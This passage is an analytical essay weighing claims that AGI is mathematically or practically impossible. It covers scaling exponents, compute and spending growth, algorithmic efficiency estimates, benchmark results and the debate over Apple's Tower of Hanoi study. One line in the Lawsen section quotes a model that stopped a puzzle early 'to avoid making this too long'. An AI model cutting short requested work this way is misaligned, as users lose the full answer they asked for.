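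Rapaport also doubts the second step. AI researchers mostly want to reproduce what cognition achieves, which doesn't require copying how the brain does it. A system doesn't have to be perfect either. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers have accidents, and Rapaport thinks the relevant question is whether the cars would have fewer serious ones.

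His point about prediction seems the most important. People hold conversations even though nobody can predict exactly what a friend will say next. Similarly, a weather model can generate a realistic year of weather without being able to predict the weather on a particular day next year. An AGI would have to produce behaviour within the human range, which is a much weaker requirement than predicting one person's behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith could still be right that no computer will manage even this, but they would need an argument that doesn't depend on exact prediction.

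### General relative to what?

In several of these arguments, AGI must succeed on every possible problem. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that general intelligence has no precise meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, how likely each task is, how to measure performance, and what resources the system may use. A system could then be general for one mixture of tasks and not for another. He calls claims of AGI that leave these things out "not false but undefined".

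By this standard, people aren't fully general. Majumdar writes that human competence depends on a narrow range of tasks people have adapted to, and that people fail at some tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. He also thinks that defining AGI as the ability to solve any problem either makes AGI impossible, because some problems are uncomputable, or makes the definition's meaning depend entirely on which problems count.

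He also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mixture of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI, by making tasks on which it fails more common. If changes are measured by how much probability moves, this is true only of a system already at the maximum allowed failure rate. Suppose a system may fail on at most 2% of tasks and actually fails on 1%. Moving half a percent of the probability to tasks it can't do raises its failure rate to at most 1.5%, so it still qualifies.

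Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem but reaches a different conclusion from Schlereth's. He argues that no procedure can correctly certify, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI, and that a system can't reliably certify itself as one either. A particular system could still be an AGI, and people could gather evidence about it by testing it on tasks they specify.

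## What the arguments share, and how fast the budget moves

The table lists the target, method class, demand and budget of each main argument so far, and the evidence for the step it depends on most.

| Argument | Target | Methods covered | Resource | Growth of demand | Budget assumed | Central step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-by-Learning (van Rooij and colleagues) | Human-like behaviour, slightly above chance | All machine learning | Computing time | Faster than any polynomial | Any polynomial | Proved for arbitrary data, assumed for human data |
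| Small exponents (Coveney and Succi) | Scientific reliability | Pretrained language models | Compute and power | 1,000 to 1 million times per halving of the loss | No figure | Measured, then extrapolated |
| Exponential data (Marcus) | AGI | Larger models of the current kind | Training examples | The same factor for each equal gain in accuracy | Available data | Measured on captioned images, then extrapolated |
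| Fixed computation per token (Sikka and Sikka) | Tasks of n³ steps or more | Language models and agents built on them | Operations | n³ or faster | One pass through the model | General theorem proved, its use for whole answers assumed |
| Cost of reinforcement learning (Ord) | Another GPT-sized jump | Reinforcement learning as of 2025 | Compute and electricity | A million times per jump | World electricity supply | Measured on a few charts, then extrapolated |
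| Diagonal proof (Mohsin and colleagues) | No errors on any task | Every model a program can list | None | None | Unlimited | Proved |
| Infinite Choice Barrier (Schlereth) | Near-optimal answers to every problem | All algorithms | None | None | Unlimited | Presented as a proof, but the proof fails |
| Minds are not machines (Landgrebe and Smith) | Human-level intelligence | All software | None | None | Unlimited | Argued, not proved |

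The proofs cover very wide classes of methods, but most apply to AGI only if it has to meet a standard that people don't meet either, such as learning from any source of data or never making a mistake. The measurements describe only particular real systems, so using them in these arguments requires extrapolating to larger scales and then to AGI.

### Fixed methods

A measured demand function describes the method used in the measurements, so it can become misleading when a better method appears. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks common in language modelling before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring the loss down to 3.4 above its floor, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5 above the floor. The gap widens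 because the two designs have different scaling exponents.

Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation implies that a sceptic who measured LSTMs in 2016 and projected forward to the budgets of 2023 would have overestimated the compute needed by a factor of about 350, even relative to what an early transformer needed.

Their experiments also give sceptics some support. When they removed four later improvements from the transformer, its exponent hardly changed, and all the smaller innovations they tested together reduced compute by less than a factor of ten. Most improvements seem to lower the curve without making it steeper. Improvements to the exponent therefore seem rare, and the transformer is the main recent example.

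### Targets without a number

Few of these arguments say how much compute AGI would take. One that does is in *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote between an invented sceptic and an invented believer. The sceptic infers from scaling curves that a system able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP of training compute and 100,000 times more data than seems to exist. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the sceptic's compute figure is about 200 million times larger.

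The figure of 10³⁵ FLOP makes the argument testable, but it depends on an unusually strict target. Patel explains in a footnote that this is the point at which a model's output would be indistinguishable from human writing over the length of a whole manuscript. A paper can be correct and useful even if a statistician could tell that no person wrote it. The figure also comes from pretraining curves, so it leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds.

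Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right.

### Compute, money and power

Most of the budgets in the table are fixed or missing, while the real budget has grown fast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying those two rates gives 5.2-fold growth a year, which accounts for the whole trend. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from extra spending.

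The recent part of the trend is less certain because developers disclose little about their closed models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports limited data on their training runs since early 2025. Spending and power are easier to track. The article estimates that capital spending on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company forecasts more than 10 gigawatts in 2027.

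Supply is growing more slowly than the leading developers' demand. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the two had 15–20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years, and after that they can grow only about as fast as the world total.

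With chips improving by 49% a year, spending would then have to grow 2.7-fold a year to keep computing power growing fourfold each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, or around a sixth of current annual world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

Developers are also close to exhausting another source of growth, longer training runs. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

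Electricity is not yet scarce on a global scale. OpenAI's figures imply that computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, requires about 1.1 kilowatts. At that rate, the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 would draw 18 gigawatts, or half a percent of the world's average generation. But if that demand tripled every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, it would take less than five years to exceed the world's current generation.

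Local shortages appear much sooner. Belova and colleagues argue that the pursuit of AGI through ever larger general-purpose models faces grid failures and heavy water use in particular places, and that running models has replaced training them as the main energy burden. A new gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. These are good reasons to expect the budget to grow more slowly, but they don't show whether AGI needs more than the budget will provide.

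### How fast algorithms improve

Developers also learn to get more from each unit of compute. Researchers measure this by how much the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year, and their estimates differ enormously.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the usual reference, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. That figure covers only pretraining, and more recent estimates of the rate are higher.

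Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started by putting models and tests on a single scale. If C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and α is a number that describes how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty, the predicted score is

σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

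They then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods:

1. Within a family of models trained in the same way at different sizes, differences in capability come from compute. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average gain of 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7.
2. Among frontier models, about 0.297 units of improvement a year remained after they subtracted the effect of compute.
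3. To gain 0.297 units through compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much of it. Efficiency therefore improved about sixfold a year.

The first step is the weak point. The Llama 3.1 family gained much less from compute than the other two, so it yields an estimate of 20-fold a year instead of four- or fivefold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference, and their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

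The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least compute that any model had used to reach a given score. Between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and about 60-fold by another. In the comments on a forum copy of the post, one reader objected that the results for single capability levels were wildly inconsistent, ranging from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The reader added that later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to inference. The author agreed that the exact number was unreliable but still expected about 20-fold a year.

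Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews such estimates and gives a best guess of 10-fold, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

| Source | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 times | Frontier models |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 times | All training, including reinforcement learning |
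| MIRI | 20 times | 2 to 200 times | Catching up with earlier models |

Reproducing an ability is easier than achieving it first, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one that already has it. AGI would be a new ability, so MIRI's figure probably overstates how quickly its cost would fall before anyone has built it. The lower estimates are a better guide here.

### A thousandfold increase

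Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor e, an R-fold increase in effective compute takes

log R / log(c × e) years

At an exponent of 0.1, the more optimistic figure that Coveney and Succi use, halving the loss requires 1,024 times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase would take 4.3 years. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the increase would take 2.6 years.

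An exponent of 0.05 makes the increase a million-fold. Toby Ord used this figure in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. He said that developers have already halved the error once at that price, and that after one more halving it would probably be "game over". At 15-fold annual growth, a million-fold increase takes 5.1 years and the halving after it another 5.1. (The cost is probably lower once one allows for the floor in the loss.)

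If a task takes 2ⁿ steps, the same 15-fold growth raises the largest feasible n by only about four a year. The arguments that depend on forecasting the budget are therefore the ones based on power laws.

Patel's invented sceptic also asked for a finite amount of compute. At 15-fold growth a year, going from Grok 4 to 10³⁵ FLOP would take about seven years. The cost of a training run, growing 3.5-fold a year, would rise about 7,000-fold in that time. If the first run cost $500 million, the last would cost $3.5 trillion, or roughly 3% of annual world output. Without gains in efficiency, the step would take 12 years and the final run would cost more than ten times annual world output.

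### If spending stops growing

If developers held their spending constant, better chips would still give them about 1.49 times as much compute each year. How fast the budget grows would then depend on whether algorithms keep improving.

| Growth of compute per year | Growth of efficiency per year | Time for 1,024-fold | Time for a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
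| 5 times | None | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |
| 1.49 times (flat spending) | 3 times | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.49 times (flat spending) | 1.5 times | 8.6 years | 17 years |
| 1.49 times (flat spending) | None | 17 years | 35 years |

A reply to Ord, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, uses nearly the same assumptions as the third row. If investment levels off as a share of the economy, annual gains of threefold from algorithms and 1.4-fold from hardware still increase effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years. The reply bases its forecast of "continued immense growth in capabilities" on this calculation.

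But the two growth rates may not be independent. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so part of what looks like yearly progress in algorithms may come from using the same algorithm with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes whose benefits grow with scale, the transformer and Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between model size and data, account for 88% (on a logarithmic scale) of the gains they could reconstruct. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year, which is the basis for the fourth row.

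That row may be too pessimistic. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to much larger ones. They also left out improvements in training data and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the recent progress, and notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that with compute held fixed, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, with a wide range of 0.1 to 0.5. The recent pace was 0.55, so their central estimate is a little over half of it.

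In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thinks the slowdown may take time to appear because a lot of new compute is about to arrive and developers still have engineering improvements to make. This is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast that within a few years, either growth in frontier compute will slow or frontier compute will come to dominate the industry. Epoch AI adds that this would not create a "wall", since the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending were flat.

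So if spending stopped growing, progress would probably slow by a factor of two or more. That would make AGI impossible only if AGI also required far more effective compute than is used today, and none of the arguments shows that it does.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

A prediction that progress will soon stop is easier to test than a theorem, and recent results have been hard on such predictions.

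In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated models' time horizons, meaning the length of task a model completes half the time. The estimate was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction two months later lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer time horizons, so the series can't currently show whether growth has continued, slowed or sped up since then.

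ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to succeed in unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. These scores are comparable because they all come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day as its 62.7% result, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that uses memory-management features OpenAI designed.

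The best model solved about 5% of the problems in Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath when the tier appeared in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had corrected and shortened the problem set in between, but errors in the original set can't explain most of the rise.

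The combined scale shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A search for a change of pace in the original data found that progress roughly doubled in speed around April 2024. But the search also found accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that contained none, so its result would be weak evidence without METR's data, which supports it.

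These results are strong evidence against the idea that language-model systems had reached a limit by 2024 or 2025. They are much weaker evidence about Ord's forecast, which concerns 2027 and later. He also points out that time horizons may keep rising because developers spend more on inference, and a test that ignores cost won't detect this.

Benchmark scores cannot refute an asymptotic theorem, but they are relevant to claims that people add to one, such as van Rooij and colleagues' claim about the performance of existing systems.

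A high score also doesn't establish that AGI will follow. All three tests have answers that a program or an expert can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Ho and colleagues write that benchmarks often lack realism and leave out much economically useful work. A system could score 100% on all three and still be unable to run a research group or learn a new job over several months.

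### Whether today's systems are still in the class

The systems behind these results are language models that developers have also trained by reinforcement learning. They write chains of thought, run programs and try several approaches to a problem. An argument about language models trained only to predict text may no longer apply to them.

Coveney and Succi's exponents are the clearest case, since they describe pretraining alone. Patel's invented sceptic had a similar focus in 2023, objecting that nobody had shown reinforcement learning could raise a model's underlying abilities. Nine months later, OpenAI's charts for o1 were evidence against that objection, though Ord credits much of the gain to longer reasoning.

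Ord's own argument does cover reinforcement learning and inference, but not any new way of scaling that developers might find.

The AI-by-Learning theorem is harder to avoid by adding components. Dr. Ingenia's method can include any fast program, so the theorem still covers a system that trains against an automatic checker. It doesn't cover a system that runs experiments or chooses questions to ask people, because it assumes the learner receives only random samples. The diagonal proof covers even these systems if a computer could simulate everything they interact with.

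GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, even though the model itself was unchanged. Someone who says that "language models" can't do a task therefore has to decide whether the harness counts as part of the method, and people on opposite sides of this debate often seem to decide differently.

### What researchers and companies expect

The most quoted survey on this question comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). A panel of 24 researchers surveyed 475 people alongside its report on the future of AI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. About two thirds of the participants worked at universities, and just over half were in North America.

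The question covered all current approaches to AI, so the headline is narrower than the question respondents answered. Respondents also chose which topics to comment on. AAAI (2025) states that only 31% of them answered questions for the chapter on robots and other AI systems with bodies, and warns that this self-selection could bias the results. The same could be true of the AGI question. The survey also predates nearly all the results described above, and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

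Gary Marcus reached the same conclusion much earlier. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) recalls warning in March 2022 that scaling laws are observations that might not last, and that predicting words is not the same as understanding. He argues that "pure scaling" has since failed to produce AGI, citing Grok 3's disappointing results despite training with 15 times as much compute as Grok 2. He expected reasoning models to help mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data. He also predicted a major financial correction.

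Investment has grown enormously since Marcus wrote that, and progress has far exceeded the "mild improvements" he described. His narrower claim has held up better. Developers did turn to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning instead of relying on larger pretrained models alone, and he had written that scaling might be part of the solution if it came with new ideas.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among those who ridiculed Marcus in 2022. By September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy was quoting LeCun's view that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He and Marcus now agree on this, though neither relies on a proof.

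The companies expect the opposite. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that if the trend in time horizons continues, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies know more than outsiders about their unreleased models, but they also need investors to believe in rapid progress.

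Ho and colleagues, whose work Google DeepMind funded, extrapolate to a time horizon of about 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this forecast naive because it assumes compute and algorithms will keep improving as they have.

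## How a preprint of this kind is judged

People will know by October 2028 whether Ho and colleagues' forecast was right, but a claim that AGI is mathematically impossible has no such date, so readers have to judge it by its reasoning. Many of these claims first appear as preprints, which are papers released before, or without, peer review, and journalists may report them before any specialist has replied.

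### Six checks

A reader can check a good deal without following every line of the proof:

1. Write out the theorem with its quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some") and compare it with the abstract. The time hierarchy theorem shows that with less time, computers can't solve *some* problem. Sikka and Sikka's Theorem 1 is about *every* task above a certain complexity.
2. Replace "AGI" with something machines already do, as Guerzhoy did with ImageNet. The argument that small errors ruin long outputs would also rule out sending files over noisy lines. If a line corrupts one bit in 10,000, the chance that a one-megabyte file arrives intact is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. Engineers solved this long ago with codes that detect and repair errors.
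3. Ask whether the argument would rule out people too. The diagonal proof applies to anyone a computer could simulate.
4. Put in real numbers. Chen and colleagues' theorem about multi-layer transformers is correct, but with realistic settings it applies only to impossibly long prompts.
5. Find the step from the formal object to the real system. For van Rooij and colleagues, it is the step from any distribution that a program can sample to the distribution of human behaviour.
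6. Ask what observation would count against the claim. Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027, which people can check. Sikka and Sikka's definition of hallucination includes some correct answers, so correct answers alone can't count against them.

A paper can fail several of these checks and still contain a correct theorem, but the theorem then supports a narrower conclusion than the one stated in the abstract.

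### Ten minutes with a proof

Most readers don't have time for even this much. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), Aaronson asked how to decide within ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. Some of his signs concern presentation, such as not using TeX (the standard typesetting program for mathematics), ignoring earlier work, or writing at length about "deep philosophical implications".

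Other signs concern the mathematics. The authors may misunderstand the question or contradict a known impossibility result without mentioning it. Their argument may prove too much, as when a proof that 3-SAT takes exponential time would also work for 2-SAT, which can be solved in polynomial time. Guerzhoy argues that the AI-by-Learning theorem proves too much in this way.

Aaronson's last sign is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. He calls it the hardest sign to apply but often the decisive one. Sikka and Sikka start from a textbook theorem from 1965 and conclude that all agents based on language models are unreliable, so a reader would be right to check how the argument gets from one to the other.

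These signs help readers decide what to read, but a paper that shows some of them can still be correct. Aaronson names two physicists, David Deutsch and Lov Grover, who made real breakthroughs without using TeX. One of his commenters thought the correct 2002 proof of a fast test for prime numbers showed three of the ten signs. Aaronson disagreed, so even experts can apply the list differently. A wrong paper can also pass the checklist. A preprint by a serious mathematician prompted Aaronson's post, and three readers told him it looked good before its author retracted the claim.

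The list also needs some adjustment for papers about AGI. Aaronson wrote it for problems like P versus NP, whose importance needs no explanation, whereas a paper about AGI can hardly avoid philosophy. He also distrusts authors who retreat to vaguer wording by the end of a paper, but van Rooij and Guest improved their claim by weakening "cannot possibly" to "cannot realistically".

He admits that an author's identity affects which papers he reads, but he leaves it off the list because of the danger of elitism. Credentials may be a reasonable way to decide what to read, but they aren't evidence for or against a proof.

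### Moderation, peer review and replies

Many of these preprints appear on arXiv, a public server where volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like a scientific paper, but don't check its proofs. In October 2025 the server's computer-science section tightened its practice for review articles and position papers. A journal or conference must now accept these papers after peer review before authors can submit them to arXiv, according to its announcement, *Attention Authors* (2025). The Decoder reported that arXiv was responding to a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated.

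Ordinary research papers are not affected. 404 Media corrected an article that had implied arXiv no longer accepted computer-science papers still under review. An essay arguing that AGI is impossible might therefore need peer review before arXiv accepts it, but a preprint that supports the same argument with a theorem probably would not.

Peer review is a stronger check, but its value depends on the reviewers' expertise. The AI-by-Learning theorem passed peer review at *Computational Brain & Behavior*, a journal for mathematical and computational models of the mind. Its reviewers were well placed to judge whether the paper mattered to cognitive science. But the disputed step is in complexity theory, and reviewers for a learning theory conference would probably have asked sooner what D was allowed to be.

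A published reply can be more informative than either, because it identifies a specific step that others can check. But the reply may be no better vetted than the original. A lack of replies isn't evidence that a paper is correct, since specialists may not think a weak paper is worth their time.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. In 2008, Aaronson considered the suggestion that everyone use one, so that nobody would have to guess whether a proof was valid. He compared it to pointing out in an emergency room that the patient should have worn a seat belt. Formal proofs were very slow to write then. Language models can now write many of them, so a machine-checked proof like the one Schlereth claims to have is much easier to obtain.

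A proof assistant checks whether a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions its user supplied. Suppose someone defines an AGI as a program that correctly decides, for every program, whether that program will stop. Turing proved that no such program can exist, so a proof assistant would accept the theorem that AGI is impossible. It would also accept the theorem with any other word in place of "AGI", because the proof depends on the definition and not the name.

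A reader of a machine-checked proof can skip the steps, but should check the definitions, the axioms and the exact statement of the result. An author can simply assume the disputed step as an axiom. Machine checking would have caught the faulty formula in Mohsin and colleagues' proof that some task makes every model err infinitely often, but it would not have settled whether infinitely many errors matter.

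### Apple's puzzles

Sikka and Sikka, like Schlereth, cite an experiment by Apple researchers to support their proofs. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. They distrusted mathematics benchmarks because the answers may have leaked into the training data. For instance, models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better.

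In the Tower of Hanoi, the best known of the puzzles, n disks of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This requires moving the n − 1 smaller disks off the largest, moving the largest, and then moving the others back on top of it. The smallest number of moves, M(n), is therefore 2M(n − 1) + 1, which works out to 2ⁿ − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023.

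The other puzzles were Blocks World (rearranging stacks of blocks), Checker Jumping (swapping two rows of checkers) and River Crossing (described below). Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without extended reasoning, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per answer. They ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and used a simulator to check every move.

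On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and at large sizes both kinds failed almost completely. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks. Near that point they started to write less reasoning, despite having plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

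Others left out the word "may". VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* quotes the software entrepreneur Ruben Hassid, who said that Apple had "just proved" that such models "don't actually reason at all". Apple's study tested a few models from early 2025 and contains no theorem, so it cannot by itself establish a barrier for later models.

### A joke with a correct objection

The best-known reply is Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of the paper, and Lawsen removed the model from the author list only because arXiv doesn't allow AI authors. The Decoder reported that he later said he had meant the paper as a joke. Kellogg (2025) quotes him as saying he learned that the joke wasn't obvious when a researcher told him they regularly had to review conference submissions of about the same quality.

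The reply's best point is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat for three, this is impossible for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and counted the models' failure to solve them as errors. They have since restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs, citing a shift in "puzzle dynamics" at larger sizes. They add that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although three pairs can cross in only 11 moves.

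Lawsen's other main objection was that the models ran out of tokens before they could finish their answers. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which is within the 64,000-token limit, and listing them for 13 takes about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues accepted this objection for the largest puzzles and removed those with more than 12 disks. But the moves for eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks.

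The first version of the reply put the limit at about seven disks, very close to the collapse. It assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step, so the tokens needed grow as the square of the number of moves. Models don't do this, and Lawsen withdrew the assumption. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) makes the same assumption, so it also has token use growing quadratically.

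In the revised version, Lawsen suggests that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that declined to continue "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some failures, but it doesn't explain why Shojaee and colleagues found that, with eight disks, the first wrong move came after about 40 of the 255 moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, and nearly all their programs worked. He admits that he ran too few trials for a firm conclusion, and the program is a standard exercise that the models had probably seen in training.

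In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed the reply as an "error-ridden joke". That is fair for much of it, but its River Crossing objection was correct, even though the reply was a joke written mostly by a language model.

### Why the collapse looks sudden

A small error rate can look like a collapse because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. The table, like LeCun's argument, is based on a fixed error rate and no corrections.

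| Disks | Moves | Solved, with 1% errors per move | Solved, with 0.2% errors per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 94% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 88% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 78% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 60% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 13% |

With a 1% chance of error on each move, the success rate falls from 73% at five disks to 8% at eight, although the model is no worse at any single move. Shojaee and colleagues reject the related explanation that random token sampling causes the errors. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token, its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. But a model without randomness can still choose a wrong move, so this test doesn't rule out accumulating errors.

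The paper's other results suggest that the error rate depends on the size of the puzzle, and that accumulated errors explain only part of the collapse. Claude solved five disks almost perfectly, which implies an error rate of roughly 0.2% per move or less. At that rate it should have solved eight disks most of the time, but it almost never did. It also got past move 100 with 10 disks but made mistakes before move 50 with 12.

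### Later tests

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To get around the output limit, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often moving back and forth without making progress. The output limit clearly wasn't the whole problem, though the percentages are rough because there were only ten trials per size.

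The results for River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. Taking 100 pairs across requires 197 trips, but they repeat a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, which has very few solutions. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

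In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reported a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system divides the task into very small steps, asks a language model about each step several times, and chooses the answer by vote. Single models still failed beyond five or six disks, so the result doesn't contradict Apple's measurements. It shows that people can build a reliable system from unreliable calls to a language model, at least when each step is simple and the overall method is known.

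Newer models have also improved at Blocks World. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro solved such problems and still did well when the researchers disguised them. Its reasoning lengthened in proportion to the complexity of the plan, whereas the models in Apple's study wrote less as they approached their limit. Researchers still use the puzzles to study why models fail. *LEAD* (2026), for example, separates mistakes in choosing a move from mistakes in keeping track of the position.

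The remaining disagreement is mostly about tools. Lawrence Chan, of METR, argued that a language model with a code interpreter can solve the puzzles, and asked why a discussion of AGI should consider the model alone. Shojaee and colleagues answer that a teacher who sets an integration exam wants to know whether the student understands integration, and an answer produced by software doesn't show that. Testing the model alone is a reasonable way to study how it reasons, but a claim about AGI has to cover the whole system, including its tools. People also use paper and computers for long calculations.

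### "Mathematically doomed to fail"

*Hallucination Stations* attracted wide attention in January 2026, months after Sikka and Sikka posted it. Wired's *The Math on AI Agents Doesn’t Add Up* introduced it with "A research paper suggests AI agents are mathematically doomed to fail", then noted that the industry disagreed. Other sites repeated the headline and opening. Briefly's *The Math on AI Agents Doesn't Add Up* includes Vishal Sikka's remark to Wired that "There is no way they can be reliable". A reader who stopped there would have missed that he also conceded to Wired that added components can overcome the problem.

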